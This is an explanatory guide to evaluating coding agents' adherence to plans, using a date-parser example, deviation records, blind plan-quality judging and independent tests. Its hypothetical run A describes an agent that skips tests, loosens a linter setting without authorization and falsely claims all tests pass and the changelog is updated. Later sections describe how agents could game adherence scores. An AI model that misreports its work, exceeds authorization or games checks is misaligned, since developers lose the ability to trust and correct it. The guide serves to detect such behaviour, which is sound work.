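Willroth and Atherton (2024) propose a table in *Best Laid Plans* for recording deviations from preregistrations. They define a deviation as any discrepancy between what researchers said they would do and what they did. Each deviation gets its own row, so they are easy to count. After journal editors commented on a draft, Willroth and Atherton added a section for "unregistered steps", decisions that the plan left open. Agents often make such decisions. Step 3 of the date-parser plan covers empty input but doesn't specify whether a string of spaces counts as empty. Either choice follows the plan, so the evaluator should list it separately from the deviations.

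The record of each deviation should show what the agent had already seen when it gave its reason. An agent might decide to skip a slow test suite before running any tests, or it might abandon the suite after seeing the first failures, and it could give the same reason both times. The same problem arises in clinical trials. *Effects of Adding a Structured Exercise Programme to Ergonomics Training* (2026), a report of a trial with dairy farmers, discloses four deviations from the registered protocol. The researchers dropped one questionnaire before they collected any data, so the results could not have influenced that decision. They chose the trial's single main outcome after data collection, when the results could have influenced them.

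#### Linked deviations

The field for later effects shows when one deviation caused another. Suppose the agent replaces the parser with an outside library in step 3. The test from step 2 imports the old parser, so it no longer runs, and step 4 is left incomplete. The evaluator should keep both records but link them, or the run will appear to contain two independent deviations.

### The four records for run A

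Suppose run A has ten actions. The agent reads the code in actions 1 to 6, changes the parser in action 7, writes the test in action 8 and runs it in action 9. In action 10 it turns off the linter's warning about unused imports. It then ends with this message: "Empty dates no longer crash the parser. I added a test, all tests pass, and the changelog is up to date. I also relaxed a noisy lint rule."

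The evaluator derives four records from the trajectory. All four refer to version 1 of the plan, and nobody authorized any of the deviations.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2 and 3 | 4 | None | 5 |
| Type | Reordered | Partly done | Added | Omitted |
| Planned | Write the test, then change the parser | Run the new test and the existing suite | No change to the linter | Update the changelog |
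| Done | Changed the parser, then wrote the test | Ran only the new test | Turned off the warning about unused imports | Did not edit the changelog |
| Evidence | Actions 7 and 8 | Action 9, the only test command in the run | Action 10 and the change to the configuration file | No edit to the changelog in any action or in the final code changes |
| Stated reason | None | None | "Noisy", in the closing message, after the edit | None |
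| Recorded by | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Effect on later steps | The agent never saw the new test fail | None | None | None |

A change of order can matter even when the agent completes both steps, as in Record 1. The parser no longer crashed when the agent ran the new test, so the pass in action 9 did not show that the test could detect the crash.

The lowest-penalty alignment of run A also had a score of 4, but that score counted the late test twice and left out the half-finished step 4. The evaluator therefore can't simply create one record per mismatch.

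### Describing a deviation before judging it

Whether the deviation was a good idea goes in a separate assessment field, which someone other than the recorder fills in once the records are complete. A recorder who approves of the linter edit might describe it as "fixed the linter configuration", and one who disapproves might write "disabled a safety check". Both could accept a neutral description such as "turned off the warning about unused imports".

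Tang and colleagues' labels suggest that people and models describe events more reliably than they judge them. Two researchers and a model independently labelled 100 episodes, and the researchers then settled their differences. The model matched the settled label for the form of the problem in 84% of episodes, for its cause in 72%, and for the severity of the damage in 64%. The two researchers also agreed most often on the form. The labels were for complaints in conversations rather than plan steps, but agreement is likely to drop in the same way when labellers go from describing deviations to judging them.

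The assessor can often find out what a skipped step would have shown by carrying it out afterwards. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), the protocol for a survey experiment about AI in facial surgery, commits its researchers to this practice. For every deviation, they will report the original decision, the change, the reason and the result of the analysis as originally planned. For run A, the assessor could make three checks:

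- Run the new test on the original code. It crashes, so the agent wrote a valid test despite writing it late.
- Run the existing suite on the final code. Every test passes, so in this run the skipped suite would not have exposed a fault.
- Restore the linter setting and run the linter again. If it reports only two unused imports in the new test file, the agent could have deleted two lines instead of turning off the warning for the whole project.

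The changelog has nothing to rerun, and its importance depends on who reads it. None of the checks detects the crash in the functions that call the parser, because the crash comes from the plan rather than from a deviation.

The results go into the assessment field and don't change the description. Step 4 is still recorded as partly done, even though the suite turned out to pass. Otherwise the number of deviations would depend on luck, and an agent that always skipped the suite would have no recorded deviations until it broke something.

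### Authorized and unauthorized deviations

A deviation is authorized if someone entitled to change the plan allowed it before the agent acted. It can still be a mistake. For example, the developer might let the agent skip a slow test suite, and a fault that the suite would have caught reaches users. If the agent notices that the calling functions can't handle `None` and repairs them without asking, it corrects the plan's flaw, but the deviation is unauthorized and the developer still needs to review it.

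Authorization can come from a standing permission or a specific approval. GSD lets the agent fix bugs, add essentials such as input validation, and remove obstacles without asking. The agent must stop and ask before making structural changes, such as adding a database table or switching to another library. Under these rules, the agent could repair the calling functions without asking, because its own change to the parser caused the problem. A team that requires approval for each step would classify the same repair as unauthorized. The record should therefore name the permission that authorized a deviation, rather than just "yes".

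GSD generally lets an agent remove obstacles, but it limits this broad permission with one exception. If the agent can't install an outside package, it must not try a similar name. A language model may have invented the package's name, and a substitute could be something more dangerous. A person has to confirm the package first.

A logged approval may come from an automatic setting rather than a person. In GSD's automatic mode, the agent picks the first option at each decision point and approves most verification requests itself. The record should then give "automatic setting" as the source of the approval, so that readers don't assume someone looked at the change.

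#### Approval after the fact

Later approval doesn't make a deviation authorized. In the dairy-farm trial, the registration in force during recruitment listed four main outcomes. After collecting the data, the researchers chose a single main outcome that was not on the list and later amended the registration. Their report still describes the choice as post hoc. Likewise, if the developer notices the linter edit in the finished patch and doesn't mind it, the authorization field should still contain "none". The evaluator can add "accepted after the run" with the date.

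#### Tolerated deviations and thresholds

tianpan.co divides deviations into authorized, tolerated and unauthorized ones. Tolerated deviations are minor substitutions on a list that the team agreed beforehand, which saves reviewers from reading about every harmless change of parameter. But the post counts a deviation as authorized when the agent logs a new plan with a reason, so an agent could authorize its own deviations by explaining them. An explanation belongs in the field for the stated reason. The post's advice on logging is more useful. It recommends making the agent call one designated function before it deviates, to log the step, the reason and the new action. A developer can then see the reason before the act, and the software could wait for approval at that point.

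The post also suggests keeping unauthorized deviations below 2% of the agent's actions, a rule of thumb with no data behind it. An agent can meet this target by taking more harmless actions. The linter edit is one of run A's ten actions, or 10%. If the agent had opened another 50 files, the same edit would be one of 60 actions, or 1.7%, and the run would meet the target by that calculation. The number of unauthorized deviations per run is harder to lower this way.

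### Comparing the agent's account with the trajectory

Both GSD and the Codex guides rely on the agent to record its own deviations. The agent may be the only source for reasons it didn't write down at the time, but its account can be incomplete or wrong. In January 2026, DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published one user's account of this problem with Cline, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cline announced that it would build both halves of an application and then built only one. According to the user, who wrote the account, the agent would claim to have followed its plan when it had skipped steps. The account covers one person's experience with one agent and doesn't report how often this happened.

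The author's remedy is to have the agent write a stepwise plan in a separate file, then review, test and tick off each step before starting the next. This may well reduce forgetting, but the agent also makes the ticks, so each tick is only the agent's claim that it completed the step. GSD adds a self-check that confirms only that the files and commits named in the agent's summary exist. The agent in run A could pass this check while claiming that it had executed the plan exactly as written, because the parser and the test file exist and the summary doesn't have to mention the missing changelog entry.

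#### How common false reports are

Tang and colleagues labelled 22.58% of their 16,118 misalignment episodes from real use (about 3,600) as inaccurate self-reporting, meaning the agent misstated the status of its work, often by claiming success too early. In over a quarter of these, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a developer's condition when it visibly hadn't.

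The percentage is a share of recorded breakdowns, not of sessions or closing messages. An episode entered the data only if the developer objected in the conversation, so the data excludes false claims that nobody noticed and problems that developers fixed without comment. The share of inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell, so the rise in share doesn't show that agents made more false reports.

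#### Reconciling the two accounts

The evaluator should derive the records from the trajectory before reading the agent's summary. The next task is to collect everything the agent claimed about the plan in its closing message, checklist, decision log and commit messages. Matching the two lists gives each deviation a status:

| Deviation in run A | What the agent reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the parser before writing the test | Mentioned the fix and the test but not their order | Undisclosed |
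| Did not run the existing suite | "All tests pass" | Undisclosed, with a false report |
| Loosened a linter setting | "Relaxed a noisy lint rule" | Disclosed after the edit |
| Omitted the changelog entry | "The changelog is up to date" | Undisclosed, with a false report |

A deviation is undisclosed if the agent never mentions it. A report is false if the agent claims to have done something that the trajectory shows it didn't do. The agent in run A disclosed one of its four deviations and made two false reports. The evaluator should give both counts because a reader can find an omission by comparing the summary with the plan, but a false report makes the reader less likely to check.

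"All tests pass" is true when the assessor runs the suite, but it still counts as a false report about step 4 because it implies that the agent ran the tests. If the agent had written "the new test passes; I did not run the others", the assessor would record the same deviation but no false report.

The agent may also report a deviation that the evaluator has not recorded. For example, it might say that it edited a generated file when the log shows no such edit. Either the agent is mistaken or the evaluator missed the edit, perhaps because a script made it. The evaluator should reopen the trajectory and add a record if the agent was right. Confirmed reports are a useful check on the evaluator because they identify deviations that the first search missed.

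If the agent disclosed a deviation, the evaluator should record the agent's stated reason alongside the evidence. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the log in about 27% of all episodes, and in nearly half of those involving inaccurate self-reporting. The evaluator can therefore enter "unknown" as the reason, which is better than a plausible guess.

#### Not penalizing disclosure

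Human researchers often leave deviations undisclosed too. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans. They found that 25 had deviated, and only one of those disclosed every deviation. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, 28% of its sample, had either followed their plans or disclosed every deviation. Claesen and colleagues worry that readers may think the researchers followed the plan when they didn't. They don't treat a deviation as evidence of misconduct, and they point out that strictly following a flawed plan harms a study.

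Willroth and Atherton asked journal editors how a deviation would affect their view of a manuscript, on a scale from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average answer was 3.3 when the authors reported and explained the deviation, and 1.3 when they did not report it and it was discovered during peer review. The sample included only 34 of the 170 editors they contacted, and the question was hypothetical. Still, the gap is large, and a team that evaluates agents has good reason to judge unreported deviations more harshly than those the agent reports and explains.

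Counting only self-reported deviations penalizes agents for disclosing them. Suppose two agents each deviate 40 times over 100 runs, and one discloses 30 of these deviations while the other discloses 5. The more open agent looks six times worse by this count, and using it as a training signal would reward agents for not reporting deviations. If the evaluator instead uses the trajectory to count deviations, both agents have 40, and their disclosure rates of 75% and 12.5% favour the more open agent.

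## Judging the plan separately and reporting both results

In run B, the agent followed the whole plan without deviating, so an adherence score of 1.0 is correct. That score doesn't measure whether the fix works. Every test passes, but the program still crashes on the first record with an empty date, now in one of the functions that call the parser.

### How a failed fix becomes a recorded success

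A bad label is the simplest way to make an adherence score misleading. If a team puts the score in a dashboard column called "performance", a manager who later compares run B's 1.00 with run A's 0.60 will reasonably conclude that run B fixed the bug. The column should be called "plan adherence".

Tests can hide the failure too. Step 2 is to write a test that gives the parser empty input, and step 3 is to make the parser accept it. Both steps are based on the assumption that the bug is confined to the parser, so the new test can't reveal that this assumption is wrong. The existing tests can't either, because none of them sends an empty date through a calling function. If the evaluator counts a run as successful whenever the tests named in the plan pass, run B gets full marks for both success and adherence.

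Averaging the scores hides the failure even when a judge has rated the plan poor. Suppose the judge gives the date-parser plan 1 out of 3, or 0.33. Run B's average is then (1.00 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.67. Another run, in which the agent mostly follows a mostly sound plan, might have the same average by scoring 0.67 on both measures. That agent could do better by following its plan more closely, but the agent in run B already followed every step, so it needs a better plan. If the dashboard also averages in the plan's own tests as a third score, run B's average rises to (1.00 + 0.33 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.78.

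Published results show how badly an average can rank agents. Oota and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6 on SWE-bench Verified with four ways of planning. The last column here averages their figures for adherence and for the share of tasks solved:

| How the agent planned | Adherence | Tasks solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals divided into smaller tasks | 0.271 | 0.330 | 0.30 |
| One fixed plan | 0.311 | 0.303 | 0.31 |
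| Several competing plans, with a judge picking the best run | 0.777 | 0.296 | 0.54 |
| A plan that the agent could revise after each step | 1.000 | 0.239 | 0.62 |

The average ranks the four set-ups in the reverse order of tasks solved, although the middle two solved nearly the same number. A team that chose by the average would have picked the set-up that solved the fewest tasks. This doesn't mean that following a plan does harm, because the plans differed in the size of their steps and in how freely the agent could revise them, and both affect adherence scores. The adherence figures also come from a single pass through the tasks.

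### Keeping the judgments apart

Each judgment needs different information, and withholding the rest is the best protection against one score influencing another.

| Judgment | What the judge or tester sees | What the evaluator withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | The goal, the saved plan with any valid revisions, and the trajectory | The plan-quality score and the results of the independent tests |
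| Plan quality | The goal, the available tools and the initial plan | Everything that happened during the run |
| Task success | The goal and the finished code | The plan and the agent's closing message |

#### Judging the plan without seeing the run

Oota and colleagues give their quality judge only the goal, the tools and the initial plan. They instruct it not to use actions, tool outputs, errors, later plans or the final answer, and to assess whether the plan was "a good strategy when it was written". A judge shown the crash in the calling functions might find the plan careless, while one shown only that every test passed might overlook the same gap.

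The judge needs the copy of the plan that the evaluator saved before the first edit, because checked-off steps and test results in a later version would reveal what happened in the run.

The prompt has six criteria. Applied to the date-parser plan, they might give these results:

| Criterion | What the judge asks | Date-parser plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal coverage | Does the plan deal with every important part of the goal? | No step makes the calling functions handle the new value |
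| Tool selection | Does it choose suitable tools from those available? | No fault |
| Tool feasibility | Can the tools do what the plan asks of them? | No fault |
| Step structure | Are the steps clear, in a logical order and free of unsupported ones? | Step 3 settles on `None` before step 1 has shown what the callers need |
| Use of available information | Does it avoid work whose answer is already in the goal or context? | No fault |
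| Efficiency | Is it a sensible use of the available resources? | No fault |

A 3 on their scale means a feasible, efficient plan with no important gaps, and a 2 means minor issues. A 1 means substantial omissions or unsupported assumptions that could prevent success, and a 0 means the plan is infeasible or doesn't meaningfully address the goal. The date-parser plan fits a 1 because it assumes the callers can handle `None`. A lenient judge might treat this as a small omission and give it a 2, so the judge's written reasons matter as much as the score.

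The judge can spot this assumption without seeing any code, but it can't tell whether the assumption is false. This is a serious limitation because a coding plan's merit often depends on the repository. An evaluator could also give the judge the original code, which reveals nothing about the run, but the judge might then mark the plan down for missing something the planner had not yet read. A better option is to keep the blind score and note separately whether the original code contradicts the plan. If the planner had already read the callers and still chose `None`, it needs better instructions or a stronger model. Otherwise, the team should let it explore the code before it commits to a plan.

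A blind judge also can't assess revisions to the plan. The quality judge that Jia and colleagues use does assess them, so it has to see part of the run. An evaluator can score the initial plan blind, then score each revision separately, showing the judge only the trajectory up to that revision. People should check a sample of these scores, because Jia and colleagues' quality judge was the least consistent of the judges they tested on research agents.

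#### Keeping merit out of the adherence score

The adherence judge receives the goal as well as the plan, so it could detect that the plan is poor. Oota and colleagues tell it to ignore both the plan's merit and the final result, but a model may not fully follow that instruction.

An evaluator can test this by giving the judge run B twice and changing only the goal. According to the bug report, the callers accept `None` in the first version and need a date in the second. The plan and the actions are identical, so the adherence score should be too. If it is repeatedly lower in the second version, the judge is marking the agent down for the quality of its plan.

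#### Testing the result independently of the plan

Someone who hasn't seen the plan should write the tests for task success from the bug report, ideally before the run. For the date parser, the tester would send a record with an empty date through each function that calls the parser. Run B fails as soon as one of those functions tries to subtract `None` from today's date.

The team should also check that these tests fail on the original code and pass on a fix known to be correct. If the bug report doesn't specify what a caller should do with an empty date, the tests should accept any reasonable behaviour. Otherwise they will reject valid fixes, as some SWE-bench Verified tests did.

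### Why a quality score can't replace the tests

Oota and colleagues found that judged plan quality was at most weakly correlated with success on the household tasks of ALFWorld, which suggests that a team can't judge the plan and skip the independent tests. They ran two models with five ways of planning and executing, in two passes through 134 tasks, and calculated the correlation for each combination. None of the 20 correlations was larger than 0.181 in absolute value, and 11 were slightly negative.

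Even at a correlation of 0.181, plan quality accounts for only about 3% of the variation in success (0.181² = 0.033). With 134 tasks, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.17 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the 20 correlations did, which is about what chance would produce.

The averages show the same gap. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the tasks in an ordinary ReAct loop and 64% when its software handed out one step at a time and let it revise the rest, though its plans scored 2.84 out of 3 in both setups. When it tried several competing plans, the plans averaged only 2.53, but it completed 91% of the tasks. This comparison is less fair because the agent had several attempts at each task.

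A high score from this kind of judge doesn't show that the task will succeed, but plans can still affect success. Liu and colleagues found that removing useful phases from plans lowered the success rate. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans scored close to the maximum, which limits how strongly the scores can correlate with success. Errors by the judge would weaken the correlation further. Coding plans may be even harder to judge blind, since so much depends on code that the judge hasn't seen.

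### A form that keeps the results side by side

The form below has a separate row for each result and no row for a total. Runs A and B share a plan, so they have the same quality score.

| Result | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used for scoring | Version 1, five scorable steps, approved | Version 1, five scorable steps, approved |
| Revisions | 0 | 0 |
| Adherence: steps completed | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 5 of 5 (1.00) |
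| Adherence: planned order kept | No | Yes |
| Plan quality, judged blind | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Main flaw in the plan | Assumes that callers can handle `None` | Assumes that callers can handle `None` |
| Tests named in the plan | New test passes; agent did not run the existing suite | All pass |
| Independent tests of the callers | Fail | Fail |
| Deviations | 4: one reordered, one partly done, one added, one omitted | 0 |
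| Unauthorized deviations | 4 | 0 |
| Undisclosed deviations | 3, two of them with false reports | 0 |

The two rows of test results should stay next to each other. When the plan's own tests pass and the independent tests fail, as in run B, the plan is probably based on a mistaken idea of the bug. If the team hasn't written independent tests, that row should contain "not tested" rather than a copy of the row above.

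Run A provides a worse account of how the agent worked, particularly because of the false reports. Both patches fail to fix the problem in the same way, so a reader deciding which to deploy should choose neither.

When reporting on many runs, the evaluator should publish how often each combination of results occurred, as well as the averages. Suppose two agents each follow their plans fully in 50 of 100 runs and solve 50 tasks. The first solves only the tasks on which it fully followed its plan, while the second solves only the tasks on which it didn't. Their averages are identical, but only the first agent's plans seem to work.

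### Using the results to decide what to fix

The team first has to decide what counts as following a plan and what counts as a good one. For example, it might require every step for the first and a score of at least 2 for the second. The combination of results then suggests where to look:

| Plan followed | Plan quality | Independent tests | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | Pass | Nothing obvious to fix |
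| Yes | Good | Fail | How well the agent carried out each step, then flaws that a blind judge couldn't see |
| Yes | Poor | Pass | Whether the tests cover the flaw that the judge named |
| Yes | Poor | Fail | The planner and the information it had (run B) |
| No | Good | Pass | The deviation records, to see whether the patch needs a new approval |
| No | Good | Fail | The execution, for example by reminding the agent of its plan |
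| No | Poor | Pass | The deviations, which may show how to correct the plan |
| No | Poor | Fail | The plan, and then the execution (run A) |

The third row is easy to overlook because nothing in it appears to have failed. Run B would be in that row if the evaluator had used only the plan's tests. The judge's criticism of step 3 is a good reason to write a test for the callers, even though they might handle `None` correctly.

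Run A shows why a poor plan should usually be fixed before poor execution. If the agent had followed the plan perfectly, the result would have been run B, which fails the same tests. The false reports need attention either way, because a better plan wouldn't stop the agent from claiming that it had updated the changelog.

These are only suggestions about where to look. A team can confirm one by changing the suspected part and running the task again, but a single successful rerun proves little. Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4 solved 44.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified with its best way of planning, and 55.2% when they counted every task it solved with at least one of four ways. Three attempts with the single best way solved 53.8%, so most of the gain came from trying again rather than from matching the plan to the task. A team that tests a new plan should therefore rerun the old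 plan the same number of times.

### When the score becomes a target

If a team chooses prompts, models or training runs by their adherence scores, it will favour whatever raises the score, including changes that make the work worse. This can happen without the agent intending it. For example, a prompt that produces shorter plans will score better, so the team will keep it.

| How the score rises | Example with the date parser | Check |
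|---|---|---|
| The plan is shorter | "Change the parser. Run the new test." | Report the number of steps, and list the steps that every bug fix must include |
| The plan is vaguer | "Handle empty dates properly." | Require each step to name a target and an observable result |
| The agent revises the plan to match its actions | It drops the existing suite from step 4 just before skipping it | Also score the run against the original plan, and review the dropped steps |
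| The agent does a step in name only | It writes a test that passes whatever the parser does | Run the new test on the original code, where it should fail |
| Risky work stays out of the plan | It loosens the linter, which no step mentions | List added actions beside the score |
| The agent ignores evidence against the plan | It reads a caller that needs a date and returns `None` anyway | Test the result independently, and search the trajectory for outputs that contradicted the plan |

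Shortening the plan is probably the easiest of these. When Oota and colleagues gave plans to ordinary ReAct loops on SWE-bench Verified, the agents carried out 33–48% of plans with fewer than four steps in full and in order, depending on the model, and every model did worse on plans of four or five steps. An agent could therefore raise its pass rate by writing shorter plans, without following them more faithfully. A short plan can be right for a small fix, so length alone isn't grounds for a penalty. The blind quality judge can help because it marks down a plan that omits something the goal requires.

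The quality score has the opposite weakness, because a planner can raise it by listing many careful steps that the agent won't carry out. Reporting both scores makes either trick easier to spot, since padding a plan tends to lower adherence and removing steps tends to lower quality. An agent that writes a modest plan and follows it could still score well on both and fail to fix the bug, which only the independent tests would show.

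To catch steps that an agent completes in name only, the evaluator has to check their effects. A changelog entry that reads "various fixes" passes an automated check for a new line in the file, but users learn nothing from it. The evaluator can't check the substance of every step in every run, so a practical compromise is to have a person examine a few randomly chosen steps from high-scoring runs, provided the sample includes steps that passed the automated rules.

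Adherence scores encourage the fault in the last row of the table. In run B, the agent opened every caller in step 1, so it had already seen the code that would crash on `None` when it changed the parser. Suppose another agent notices the problem at that point, stops and asks the developer what to do. It has completed one step of five, so its coverage is 0.2, while run B scores 1.0, even though the agent that asked did more useful work. The form should record such a run as "stopped to ask after step 1", and the evaluator should leave it out of the average until the developer has answered and the agent has finished.

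### How strictly an agent should follow its plan

Liu and colleagues argue that compliance should be a "process-level signal rather than a maximized objective". In their view, an agent may adapt its instructions productively, and strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial. They suggest monitoring compliance during a run and, when a harmful deviation appears, reminding the agent of the plan or refining it. They would also use the compliance signal in training, to teach agents to follow suitable plans without memorizing one fixed workflow.

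Some of their results support this. When they removed the standard plan, all four models solved fewer issues overall, but each solved some that it had failed with the plan. After they allowed for random variation between runs, 31 such cases remained across the four models. In the cases they inspected, the plan had told the model to reproduce the bug first, and the model wrote a faulty test. It then kept trying to satisfy that test without making progress. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues caution that the model may have remembered the patch from its training data, so these cases are weaker evidence for flexibility than they first appear.

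Liu and colleagues' test of reminders gives a more practical reason not to maximize the compliance score. Repeating the plan in the agent's context every five steps raised success for all four models but clearly raised compliance for only one. A team that judged the reminders by compliance alone would have concluded that they didn't help the other three.

Strictness matters most when a step can't be undone. Imagine a plan to move customer records to a new database: back up the old one, copy the records, compare the two sets, and delete the old database along with its backup. An agent that skips only the comparison and an agent that skips only the deletion each complete three of the four steps, for a coverage of 0.75. But the first may have destroyed records that never reached the new database, while the second has just left the old database and its backup in place. No target for average adherence,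 even 0.95, protects against the first case, so the software should block any deletion until the comparison has succeeded.

A developer's approval of the plan is another reason to judge departures from it strictly. Even if the fix is right, an agent that departs from the plan makes a decision the developer expected to make. This matters more when the agent can deploy the patch itself than when the developer will review the whole patch before it takes effect.

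Departures from a plan can also do serious harm in ordinary work. In the test trajectories that Jia and colleagues used, annotators rated 52 of the 65 plan-adherence errors as high-impact, compared with 3 of the 14 plan-quality errors. However, the agents were doing web research, there were few plan-quality errors, and the same error could count under more than one measure. The figures also cover only departures that people had marked as errors, so they don't show how serious a typical departure is.

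These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can keep to the approved steps and stop when it finds a reason to change them. Stopping delays the work, perhaps for a whole night if nobody is there to answer. A team can limit the delay by marking in advance which steps the agent may adapt, as long as it logs the change, and which it needs permission to change. In the date-parser plan, the agent could be free to choose how to write the test but have to ask before changing what the parser returns or editing the callers. The evaluator can then report adherence separately for the steps that need permission and investigate every unauthorized departure from them, even if the overall score is high.
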